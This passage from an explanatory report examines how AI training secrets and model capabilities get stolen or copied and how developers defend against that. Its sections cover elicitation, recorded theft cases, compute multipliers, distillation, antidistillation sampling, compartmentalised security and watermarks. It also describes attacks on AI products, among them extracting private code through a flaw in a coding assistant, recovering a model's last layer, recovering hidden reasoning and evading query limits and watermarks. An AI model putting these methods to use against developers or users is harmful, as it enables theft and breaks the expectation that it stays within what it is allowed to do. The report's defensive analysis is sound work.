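where n is the number of people. It is about 5% for 5 people, 40% for 50 and 87% for 200. The 1% is an invented figure, but any fixed risk per person grows in a similar way.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that small teams can keep some secrets to themselves. But they think many techniques are useful only if shared with engineers, IT staff and others, and that training methods in particular often require broad access within research teams. They give no figures for how many people at a typical developer know a typical secret, and the number probably varies a lot.

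Using a technique also doesn't require understanding it. An engineer can start a training run with a new optimiser by typing its name in a settings file, without reading its code. The RAND report includes a fictional example in which a researcher who chooses training data asks how a secret recipe depends on that data. In the version with the weakest security, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. In a more careful version, the researcher gets a short summary, which is all the work requires. The two versions differ only in the company's habits, so at many companies it would be more accurate to say that many people *can* find out the recipe than that they *have to* know it.

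AI tools may increase that number. A coding assistant that can read a company's entire codebase might suggest a secret technique to an employee who has no access to the original file. According to the RAND report, researchers showed in 2025 that attackers could use a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat assistant to extract code from other people's private repositories. AI now writes most of the code at leading developers, so coding assistants presumably have access to much of it.

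A secret that many people know is also less likely to be worth $100 million. If 200 people know a technique and some of them join rival companies every year, the rivals will probably learn it before long, through theft or conversations that nobody thinks of as theft. Once every competitor uses the technique, it is no longer worth much as a secret. Secrets that stay valuable for years are therefore likely to be ones that few people know in full or whose importance rivals haven't recognised.

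### Whether the developer would notice

Copying an insight leaves the original in place, so the developer can discover the theft only by noticing the copying or its effects. Copying a file can leave a record, but a conversation usually doesn't. In an attack that intelligence officers call elicitation, someone steers a friendly conversation towards the information they want, and the employee may never realise it had a purpose. Conferences are well suited to this because researchers go there to talk about their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that former employees may also pass on a secret without knowing it is one.

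A subtle training trick may also leave no visible sign in the finished model, so the developer couldn't find it by testing a rival's product. Even a paper from the rival describing the same trick wouldn't prove theft, because the rival's researchers might have discovered it themselves. A watermark or a distinctive error can sometimes show where a document came from, but a correct idea rewritten in someone else's code has neither.

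Detection therefore depends more on the channel than on the length of the secret. An employee who emails 30 lines of code to a private address may leave a clear trace in the company's logs, whereas one who describes a large system over several dinners leaves none. Shortness helps because it lets the thief use a channel without logs, while someone who wants weights has to move a large file.

### What the expert ratings can support

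Brass-Gershovich and colleagues relied on 20 experts for the judgement that such attacks are practical. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed separately in writing. The researchers also interviewed eight experts. The experts stated whether each attack vector was feasible for each of five classes of attacker, and the researchers combined these yes-or-no answers into scores from 1 to 5.

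The experts were most concerned about attacks that work through people, including employees who accidentally reveal something in conversation. They also judged several methods feasible for the weakest class of attacker, roughly one person with limited security skills, a few days and up to $1,000. These methods included tricking staff, using carelessly exposed passwords and learning from former employees. They succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes.

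A high score means most of the experts thought an attack could work. It doesn't measure how often anyone tries the attack, how often it succeeds or whether the attacker would gain anything valuable. The appendix that the report cites for the full scores contains none, so nobody outside the project can check how closely the experts agreed on a particular method. They disagreed about some physical threats. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered soundproofing and shielding essential against foreign states, while some with ordinary cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that these measures were worth the cost.

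The expert group included four security engineers, four security leaders and three specialists in attacks through people, but only one AI researcher and one AI safety expert. It was better placed to judge whether an eavesdropper could capture a conversation, and whether a company would notice, than how many valuable techniques are short enough to pass on that way or how many colleagues need to know them. Participants did discuss insights that someone could share in a 30-minute call, and the value of knowing what *doesn't* work. This second point suggests that a departing researcher can save a new employer money without revealing any code, by advising against an experiment that has already failed.

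### Recorded thefts of code and know-how

The best documented case involves Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. During this time Ding was setting up an AI company in China and told potential investors he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

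In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts on 20 August because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood, although the evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

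On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

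Ding took bulk files about hardware and large software systems, which are almost the opposite of a few lines of code. Know-how evidently doesn't have to be short to be easy to steal, since a feeble and disorganised thief spent nearly a year removing thousands of pages and still had a job at Google eight months after his last upload. But the uploads and downloads gave prosecutors dates, documents and an account in Ding's name, none of which would have existed if he had only remembered one good idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use this case as their only example of the risk from former employees, though it is weak evidence about what people carry away in their heads.

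xAI's lawsuit against Xuechen Li, a former engineer there, also concerns files. In August 2025 the company alleged that Li had copied confidential material from a work laptop to a personal system around the time of accepting a job at OpenAI. The judge who dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI in June 2026 found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to misappropriate trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). That ruling doesn't settle whether Li took anything.

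An intrusion at OpenAI in early 2023 comes closest to what Amodei described. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into an internal forum where employees discussed the company's latest work. The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from these discussions, but didn't reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. A forum thread is long enough to contain a technique like Muon, but nobody has published what the hacker read, so it isn't publicly known whether it included anything worth $100 million. OpenAI noticed the intrusion and told its staff in April 2023, but the public learned of it more than a year later.

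None of the three cases involved a known theft of a few lines of code, but this is weak evidence against the argument if such thefts are hard to detect. Suppose that thieves had taken ten short secrets and ten large sets of files, and that the chance of discovery was 5% for each short secret and 50% for each set of files. On average, five of the file thefts would be discovered, but there would be a 60% chance that none of the short-secret thefts were, and the record would then look much the same as if nobody had ever stolen a short secret. Court cases are therefore a poor guide to how often short secrets are stolen, and companies that discover such a loss have good reasons to keep quiet about it.

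## Whether a stolen piece of code is enough

A thief who steals a valuable piece of training code still has to train a model with it, and the code's value depends heavily on how large a model they can afford to train.

### What a compute multiplier is worth

Researchers usually measure a training technique by how much computing it saves. If a technique lets a developer match the old results with half the computing, it has a compute multiplier of 2. For a multiplier m, the share of the cost saved is

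1 − 1/m

The table applies this to three budgets. The multiplier of 1.19 is a real measurement for a recent optimiser.

| Cost of the run without the technique | Saving with a multiplier of 2 | Saving with a multiplier of 1.19 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $500 million | $160 million |
| $100 million | $50 million | $16 million |
| $10,000 | $5,000 | $1,600 |

The same few lines of code can therefore be worth $50 million to one thief and $5,000 to another. They save nothing for a thief who has no hardware and no money to rent any.

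A developer can also spend the full budget and get a better model. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. If p is a model's score, ten times as much computing raised ln(p / (1 − p)) by 0.79 on average. Doubling the computing would raise it by 0.24, a useful but modest improvement that would take a model from 50% to about 56%.

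### How fast techniques improve

The best-known estimate of progress in training techniques comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who calculated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two similar figures, Amodei's guess of about a fourfold improvement a year and a study of prices that gives about a threefold improvement a year.

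If everyone's methods improve at this rate, a secret technique with a multiplier of m puts its owner ahead by

8 × log₂(m) months

A multiplier of 2 gives a lead of eight months, a multiplier of 1.19 gives two months, and a multiplier of 1.1 gives about five weeks. By this measure, a typical secret gives a thief a brief lead.

The average may be misleading, though. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that different assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten, and that a handful of techniques may account for much of the gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for those techniques by removing modern features from small transformers one at a time and measuring how much more computing the models then needed to reach the same error. For most features, the models needed less than twice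 as much.

The switch to transformers was different. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs, which read a text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. In the experiments, the transformer's multiplier over an LSTM grew from about 8 for weaker models to 29 for stronger ones. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the amount of computing that was typical of notable models in 2023:

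| Change | Multiplier at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| A better balance between model size and amount of data, known as Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 |
| All the other techniques they counted | 2.6 |
| **Total** | **About 3,360** |

Transformers and Chinchilla scaling make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where a multiplier of 100 counts twice as much as one of 10. Ho and colleagues estimated a larger total, 22,000, for the whole period. Better data might explain part of the difference.

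These figures depend on a very long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights. If they are even roughly right, most secrets are worth a few weeks or months, but an unpublished technique as important as the transformer would be worth years to anyone who could train at full scale. Researchers published both the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, so nobody had to steal them.

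A thief may also be unable to tell which kind of secret they have. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a technique whose benefit grows with scale can look unimpressive in a small test, and that some techniques might even make small models worse. A thief with only a few chips could try the technique, see almost no gain and discard it.

Frontier techniques may favour large training runs partly because their inventors wanted techniques that did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers found such techniques because they were rapidly increasing their computing power. Researchers with small budgets might have found different ones.

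### Computing and data

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models to the amount of compute. Training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold from the best model in the earliest part of their data to the best in the latest part, while techniques that spread through the whole field contributed a factor of 7.5, so no ordinary secret could make up for a compute gap of that size.

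Secrets mattered more for smaller models. Small developers needed 2.3 times as much computing as DeepSeek to get the same score, and about 60 times as much as Microsoft. But these ratios reflect everything a company does differently, including its datasets and any stronger models it learns from, so code may explain only part of the advantage.

Most people don't have enough computing power to use a stolen training secret, but the thieves Amodei had in mind do. Large Chinese AI companies already train models with hundreds of billions of weights or more, and their main difficulty is getting enough chips. A company with half as many chips as its rival could catch up by using a secret that made its training twice as efficient. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a thief without the hardware could sell the secret to someone who has it. They cite DeepSeek as a company that made up for limited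 hardware with better methods, though analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

Some techniques also need very little computing power. Adding "Wait" to a model's reasoning, for example, works on a model that someone else has already trained. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are especially concerned about techniques for fine-tuning and running models, because a small team could apply them to a free open-weight model.

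A thief who has the training code still needs good training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared improvements in model design between GPT-2 and OLMo 2 with improvements in public web datasets over about the same period. On what they call a naive reading, better data accounts for most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. If that is even half true, stolen training code leaves out much of what makes a model good. The thief would also need the filtered data, or the filtering rules and enough computing power to apply them to the web. But the datasets in the comparison are public, so a thief would need secret data only to do better than those datasets allow.

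### What a small group did without secrets

*Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, August 2026) describes how a small group at Tsinghua University tried to match Qwen2-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba released in 2024, using public data and methods. They aimed to do it for less than $5,090, a joke about the RTX 5090, the Nvidia gaming card they trained on.

They narrowly succeeded. A version that cost about $4,400 averaged 55.5% on 15 tests, compared with 55.1% for Qwen2-1.5B. In mathematics and code, it averaged 38.6%, compared with 40.3% for Qwen2-1.5B. A longer run costing $6,900 reached 57.8% overall, below the 60.7% of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the next model in Alibaba's series. The group estimates that training Qwen2-1.5B would cost at least $84,000 at current rental prices.

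Almost everything they used was public. The architecture was a slightly altered version of Qwen3-1.7B, the training software came from Nvidia, and the method for training with 8-bit numbers followed DeepSeek's published recipe. The 1.4 trillion tokens for the longer run came from dozens of public datasets, some of which contain text written by other AI models. The group estimated how much each main choice saved:

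| Choice | Estimated saving factor |
|---|---|
| Gaming cards instead of H200 data-centre chips | 2.7 |
| The order of the data and the handling of the last part of training | 2.4 |
| 8-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic | 1.34 |
| MuonH, a modified version of the Muon optimiser | 1.19 |

Each factor has its own baseline, so multiplying them wouldn't give a reliable total. The largest saving comes from cheap hardware, which stolen code couldn't provide.

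The $6,900 price covers only the final training run, not wages, data preparation, failed runs or trials. To choose the data, the group trained a smaller model on each of 39 samples, which by a rough calculation took 7% as much computing as the final run. They also ran the second, more expensive phase in full twice, with the data in a different order each time, but the price includes only one of these runs. The hourly cost of the cards is the group's own estimate, because Nvidia's licence terms make such cards hard to rent.

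Eleven researchers with borrowed hardware needed no secrets to match a two-year-old small model. Their training run cost $6,900, and a billion-dollar run costs about 145,000 times as much, so this is weak evidence about frontier models. It does suggest that a thief who wants only a modest model has little reason to steal training code.

### Skill that isn't in the code

Tacit knowledge is skill that people haven't written down and often couldn't write down completely. In AI it includes knowing which settings to try first and recognising early that a training run is going wrong. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with SGD, a simple older optimiser, when each step used more than 128 examples. Other researchers found that SGD with the right settings performs almost as well as Adam, the standard optimiser. Two teams can therefore reach opposite conclusions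 about the same algorithm.

MuonH, the optimiser behind Puro-2B, is a good test of how much a short piece of code contains. It adds about two lines to Muon:

```
W_new = W - learning_rate * R * U / size(U)
W = R * W_new / size(W_new)
```

U is the change that Muon proposes for a weight matrix W, and R is the size of W at the start of training. The code makes each step a fixed fraction of R and then rescales W to size R. On a $100 million run, a multiplier of 1.19 would save $16 million, so the code comes close to the kind of secret Amodei described. On the $6,900 run, it saved about $1,300.

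But most of the benefit comes from how the step size changes during training, not from the two lines themselves. Luo and colleagues trained three small models. The one with MuonH finished with an error of 3.029, compared with 3.073 for ordinary Muon. The third used ordinary Muon with its learning rate adjusted so that its steps had the same relative size as MuonH's throughout training. Its error was 3.030, so it got nearly all the gain without the two lines. A thief who copied the code but chose a poor schedule could lose much of that gain.

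How much a technique helps also depends on which others are already in use. In small-scale experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the individual gains multiplied together came to 21.7, but the actual combined gain was 7.9. A thief who already has good methods should therefore expect a stolen technique to add less than it did for its inventor.

Sometimes a technique does nothing useful without its partner. In the last part of training, Luo and colleagues tried averaging the weights from several checkpoints. The table gives the average score on the 15 tests:

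| Training method | Final checkpoint | Average of several checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Data in random order, falling learning rate | 55.99 | 55.57 |
| Best data last, falling learning rate | 57.17 | 57.18 |
| Best data last, learning rate held constant near the end | 57.12 | 57.81 |

Averaging helped only when the best data came last and the learning rate stayed constant near the end. When the group started the constant rate at step 215,000 instead of 218,000, the averaged model scored 56.80, worse than without either trick. Most of these differences are small and come from single runs, so chance may explain some of them. Still, someone who overheard only that averaging checkpoints helps could easily have made their model worse.

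These obstacles are smaller for a thief who takes more than the core idea. The settings for a training run fit in a short file, and an employee who changes jobs can explain what the file leaves out. A company that already trains large models also has engineers with most of the necessary skill. But a company that knows a method may still use it badly. After allowing for company and release date, Mertens and colleagues found that some models used their computing 41 times as efficiently as others from the same developers. Some of that gap reflects specialisation, since a model built for translation may do badly on MMLU-Pro, but it still suggests that good results depend on much more than access to a company's secrets.

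### Whether coding agents can supply the skill

A thief without skilled engineers might give the stolen code to an AI agent. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested something very similar, using 19 improvements from the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest in which Muon first proved effective. For each improvement, an agent received the previous record holder's training script, usually with a hint about what the next record holder had changed, and had up to 20 hours to write and test new versions.

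The score is the share of the known speed-up that the agent recovered:

(old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

Muon, for example, cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, so an agent that got down to 28.2 minutes would have recovered about half the gain. The researchers tested four models from early 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini was generally the best when it had a hint:

| Hint | Share of the speed-up recovered by o3-mini |
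|---|---|
| None | Under 20% |
| A description in words | 16–26% |
| A short paper | 12–25% |
| Pseudocode | 40–43% |
| All three | 24–46% |

The ranges cover five ways of organising the agent's search. Pseudocode, the hint closest to a stolen piece of code, was by far the most useful single hint. A description in words, which is more like an overheard conversation, helped much less. DeepSeek-R1 often did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it tried complicated changes and introduced bugs.

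The agents were even worse at combining improvements. When o3-mini had to build each improvement on its own earlier code, it recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third, so a few lines of code were not enough for an agent of that generation.

That result is weak evidence about agents in late 2026, which are far better programmers and now write most of the code at leading AI companies. An agent that can do that work can probably add a technique to a working training script from a description of it. So for a thief who already has a training system, a lack of skilled programmers is a much smaller obstacle than it was in 2025.

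Agents don't remove the other obstacles. In the speedrun, a test takes minutes and the target is exact. At a frontier developer, a decisive test may need a large share of the company's chips for weeks. A good agent can reduce the number of failed tests, but it can't avoid testing, and it can't learn from a small experiment how a technique will behave at a scale nobody has tried. Honest competitors can also use the same agents to search for the technique themselves. If agents make stolen ideas easier to use, they probably also make ideas easier to rediscover, which leaves a thief less time to profit.

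### Rediscovery and expiry

Ideas in AI often occur to several groups at about the same time. For example, two teams independently found the attack that recovers the last layer of a commercial language model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a secret can lose its value either because another group discovers it or because a better method replaces it. They think some secrets give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

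Puro-2B gives a rough idea of the pace. By the group's estimates, the $4,400 version used about a sixth of the computing that Qwen2-1.5B had needed two years earlier, while halving every eight months would predict an eighth. By 2026, outsiders could do better with public methods than Alibaba had done with whatever private methods it used for that model.

Leading developers can slow this down by publishing less. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) considers the case where they keep some innovations secret. Smaller developers then catch up more slowly, but they still catch up in the long run as long as some progress continues to spread.

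However, the long run may be too late in a race. A company that steals a technique just before a major training run gets the full benefit in that run, even if everyone knows the technique a year later. A spy with lasting access can also steal new techniques as the old ones become widely known. Suppose the spy obtains five techniques, each with a multiplier of 1.2. Their combined multiplier would be 2.5 if they didn't overlap, but about 1.8 if they overlap as much as those Gundlach and colleagues tested. A multiplier of 1.8 equals nearly seven months of progress at the eight-month rate.

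### Stolen weights and stolen insight

Weights, whether stolen or downloaded, can be useful on the first day to anyone with enough chips to run the model. An insight isn't useful until the next training run, but it can improve every model from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe it as the capacity to build frontier AI rather than to use one instance of it.

| | Stolen weights | Stolen insight |
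|---|---|---|
| When it becomes useful | Almost immediately | Usually after a new training run |
| What the thief needs | Chips to run the model | Usually chips to train a model, data and engineers |
| What it improves | Whatever the thief uses that model for | Every later model it suits |
| How it loses value | Better models come out | Rivals discover it or find something better |

Weights go out of date quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the computing used for frontier training grows about fivefold a year and that better methods give a further gain of about threefold, for a combined 15-fold. A model stolen today would be far behind the leading models in a year.

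An insight can gain value over the same period. Suppose a company steals a technique with a multiplier of 1.19 and uses it for three models, with planned budgets of $100 million, $200 million and $400 million. It saves $112 million in total, with $16 million from the first model, $32 million from the second and $64 million from the third. This assumes that the technique works equally well at every size and that the company wouldn't have discovered it anyway. If the company would have discovered it before training the second model, the theft saved only $16 million.

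Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. This method trains a model on people's judgements of which answers are better, and it helped turn language models into usable assistants. Someone who had stolen the method before publication would not have gained a new model, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards. Their lead over others would have shrunk once the inventors published it.

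Stolen weights and stolen training techniques have overlapping uses. Stolen weights can help a thief train later models, because the thief can use the stolen model as a teacher and see all its probabilities, and the files also reveal the architecture. A stolen fine-tuning technique can be useful within days if the thief applies it to an open-weight model. But a criminal group that wants a powerful hacking tool next week would prefer the weights, while a company with thousands of chips and a training run already planned might gain more from the technique.

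## Defences and ways to prove a copy

A developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so it has to protect an open-weight model before releasing it. The simplest protection is to release something weaker than its best model. It can also hold back the base model and publish only a fine-tuned version, but outsiders can recover the base if it releases several LoRA versions. Fine-tuning all the weights avoids that weakness. Releasing only 4-bit weights withholds some precision but doesn't prevent fine-tuning, since people could still fine-tune the leaked Mistral model, which was compressed. Any file format that ordinary software can run reveals the architecture. Anyone who runs the model may also get it to repeat its fine-tuning examples, so a developer should leave out any that must stay private.

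A licence gives the developer grounds to sue a company that breaks it, but doesn't stop an anonymous downloader. A permissive licence removes most of those grounds. For example, the Frontier Model Forum counts distilling an open model released under such a licence as authorised.

If the developer keeps the weights secret, it can store them only on a few guarded servers, never on laptops. But customers still see the model's answers, and many employees know how the model works.

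### Protecting a model's answers

Limits on logits mainly protect against calculating the weights. The limits that OpenAI and Google introduced after the 2024 attack on the last layer make that attack slower and more expensive. They protect much less against distillation, because a student model can learn from text alone.

Query limits are easy to get around with more accounts. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 averaged about 700 exchanges per account, which many honest customers would exceed. A limit would also have to be very low to prevent the copying of a narrow skill, since 1,000 good reasoning traces greatly improved the s1 model.

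Summarising the reasoning trace removes the most useful training material while giving customers some idea of how the model reached its answer. But researchers have partly recovered hidden reasoning from commercial models, so a summary protects only partly against copying.

Distillation is easier to detect across many accounts than from a single request. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to prove a theorem, which could come from a mathematician or from someone collecting training data. Removing steps from the proof would hurt both. The researchers think existing systems mostly recognise large sets of related requests only afterwards. The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with unusually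 heavy use. It also recommends that AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers compare records, because a distiller can spread requests among them.

The advisory's other suggestion, subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, could give honest customers bad answers without their knowing. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 90% of distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million accounts, it would flag 900 distillers and 9,990 honest customers. A developer would need a much lower rate of false alarms before it could responsibly alter answers in secret.

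Refusing a whole category of requests is cruder but can work. Anthropic prevents Claude Fable 5 from answering certain cybersecurity questions, and Javaheri and colleagues cite a report that this foiled a rival's attempt to copy those skills. The restriction also prevents legitimate security researchers from using the model for that work. A developer couldn't do the same for mathematics or coding without losing many customers.

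### Antidistillation sampling

A developer can also show the full reasoning trace but make it a bad example to learn from. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this by choosing each token partly for the harm it would do to a student. The developer doesn't know which model the distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own, called the proxy, as a stand-in. It makes a second copy of the proxy and nudges the weights in the direction that makes it worse at a task such as mathematics. The harm score for a possible next token is

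Δ = (ln p_worse − ln p_proxy) / ε

where the two probabilities come from the worse copy and the original proxy, and ε sets the size of the nudge. If the worse copy finds a token more likely than the original does, training on that token should push a student towards being worse. The teacher then picks its next token with a probability proportional to

exp(ln p / τ + λΔ)

Here p is the teacher's own probability for the token, τ controls how random its choices are, and λ sets the weight given to the harm.

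If the teacher gives one token a 60% chance and another 40%, with harm scores of −1 and 1, then setting τ = 1 and λ = 0.5 raises the second token's chance from 40% to 64%. Both tokens are plausible under the teacher's original probabilities, but the effects of these choices accumulate over thousands of tokens.

Savani and colleagues used a teacher with 7 billion weights and a student with 3 billion. The teacher still got 70% of the test problems right when its poisoned traces made the student worse than before distillation. Making the teacher's choices more random did the same damage to the student only after the teacher's accuracy had dropped to 20%. Poisoning the traces therefore preserves much more of the teacher's accuracy than adding randomness, but a customer would still get three wrong answers in ten.

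Accuracy also understates the harm to honest users. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes cases in which the final answer was right but the reasoning contained meaningless tokens or switched to another language. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) also found loops of repeated tokens. A distiller can notice such damage and discard the bad traces. According to the September advisory, Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

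Rewriting the trace after the teacher has finished may harm the teacher's accuracy less. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* reports that, on general knowledge questions, antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy, while rewriting raised it by up to 34.7% and left students close to random guessing on the harder test. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) found that another way of rewording traces hindered students with up to 32 billion weights.

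The most serious objection to these results is that the tests stop before reinforcement learning, which a real distiller would probably do next. Javaheri and colleagues found that this step can undo the damage. They applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. Students trained on the poisoned traces did worse at first. After reinforcement learning, those from the two weaker settings almost caught up with a student trained on clean traces, and they did better than a model that had skipped distillation. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm, and no customer would pay for a teacher weakened that much. The researchers think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial product.

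The student models had at most 3 billion weights and learned only mathematics, so larger models might behave differently. But the proposed explanation isn't specific to small models. Distillation mainly has to get a student to solve a hard problem occasionally, and reinforcement learning then makes it do so reliably. A poisoned trace may still be good enough for the first step.

### One secret at five levels of security

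None of these defences protects know-how, which people carry in their heads and discuss at work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five security levels for algorithmic insights, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Secure logins, encryption, software that watches for intruders |
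| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Sharing secrets only with teams that need them, exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Formal compartments, no personal devices, screening of new staff |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Separate encryption keys, shielded rooms, limits on travel |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated buildings, no remote work, government-style vetting |

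The main principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets into groups and giving each person access only to the groups their work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues follow a fictional researcher, Dr Chen, through all five levels as she asks about another team's secret training recipe.

At level 1, Chen logs in to the other team's files and reads the whole recipe. This hardly hinders research, but a thief who tricks any employee into giving up a password can read the recipe too.

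At level 2, Chen no longer has access to those files. She asks her manager, who asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. Chen waits a little longer, and a thief who takes over her account gets only the summary. The protection still depends on what the team leader decides to send.

At level 3, the recipe is in a compartment code-named ALPINE, which has its own confidentiality agreement. To answer a question from another compartment, an ALPINE researcher has to write a summary that leaves out the techniques. The company's software logs the transfer and raises an alert if nobody has sent material between the two compartments before, so a spy who asked one compartment after another for information would stand out. Each question now takes up a second researcher's time, and staff can't use their own devices or removable drives for research.

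At level 4, two ALPINE researchers must approve the transfer. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so a hacker who controls all of Chen's systems learns nothing more about the recipe. Her copy of the summary carries a unique mark, and software tracks any document she bases on it. The company reviews publications, restricts foreign travel and bans AI coding assistants that run on outside systems. A leading AI company can run its own assistant internally, but a smaller one might lose its main programming tool.

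At level 5, Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. An administrative office passes on her question, two researchers write an answer, and a security officer checks it. Two people then carry the answer on a storage drive to a handover point. If it raises another question, Chen has to start the process again. Nobody can work on the secrets from home, and some staff may have to live on site. Nobody can work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which is a serious problem because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

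Compartments reduce risk mainly by limiting how many people know a secret. At the 1% yearly risk per person assumed earlier, cutting that number from 200 to 20 lowers the yearly chance of a leak from 87% to 18%. Departing employees can still remember what they learned, and a rival can still make the same discovery.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that many leading developers may already have most of levels 1 and 2, and that level 3 resembles ordinary practice in defence contracting. Levels 4 and 5 would probably need government help and years of preparation. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that strict measures would be expensive but necessary against strong attackers. They disagreed about whether any particular secret was worth the cost.

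### The case against secrecy

Security can hurt a developer more than a theft would. If strict rules slow a company's research by 20%, it loses about 2.4 months of progress over a year. At the usual rate of improvement, a stolen technique with a multiplier of 1.19 gives a rival about two months. The rules would not be worthwhile if they prevented only one such theft a year, but they would be if they kept out a spy who would otherwise take five techniques.

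Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Savani and colleagues published antidistillation sampling, so other researchers could discover that reinforcement learning undoes much of its effect. A company that had invented the same method in secret might still be relying on it. A developer that hides its model's reasoning from distillers also hides it from independent safety researchers, who might notice problems. Strict compartments can cause the same problem inside a company, because a safety researcher outside ALPINE can't check the recipe for risks.

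Many techniques count as both safety research and efficiency methods, which makes it hard for a company to publish the first and keep only the second secret. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, makes models follow people's wishes more closely, and it also made them much easier to sell. If its inventors had kept it secret for commercial reasons, other developers would have had to find their own way to make models behave as people want.

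Safety is also a reason for secrecy, since some insights could make dangerous abilities easier to build. That is a good reason to protect those insights strictly, but a weak one for putting a whole laboratory under level 5 rules, especially as most techniques give only a few months' lead.

### Watermarks and implanted fingerprints

When prevention fails, a developer may want to prove that someone copied its model. A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text a model writes, can provide evidence. In one common design, a secret key and the last few tokens determine which part of the vocabulary is "green" at each step, and the model slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the green tokens. A student model trained on this text learns a weaker version of the same preference.

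To test a suspected copy, the developer gives it n short texts and measures g, the share of green tokens among its next words. If the expected share is γ, then

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

is an upper limit on the p-value, the chance of seeing so many green tokens if the model had nothing to do with the key. With an expected share of 50% and an observed share of 55%, 200 texts give a limit of 0.37, which is no evidence at all, while 1,000 texts give 0.007.

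*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) makes the watermark pattern easier for a student model to learn by favouring green tokens that already have a high probability under a proxy model. When the teacher was equally accurate on school mathematics problems under both methods, the new method gave a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for the ordinary watermark. That is a clear improvement, but a company that tested 100 models not trained on its outputs would still expect about one p-value as low as 0.01.

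Someone distilling a model can weaken its watermark by having another model rephrase the answers. A positive watermark test also doesn't show how the student model got the watermarked text, because that text can end up on ordinary web pages. But even an imperfect test would have helped in the dispute over whether Moonshot distilled Claude to make Kimi K3.

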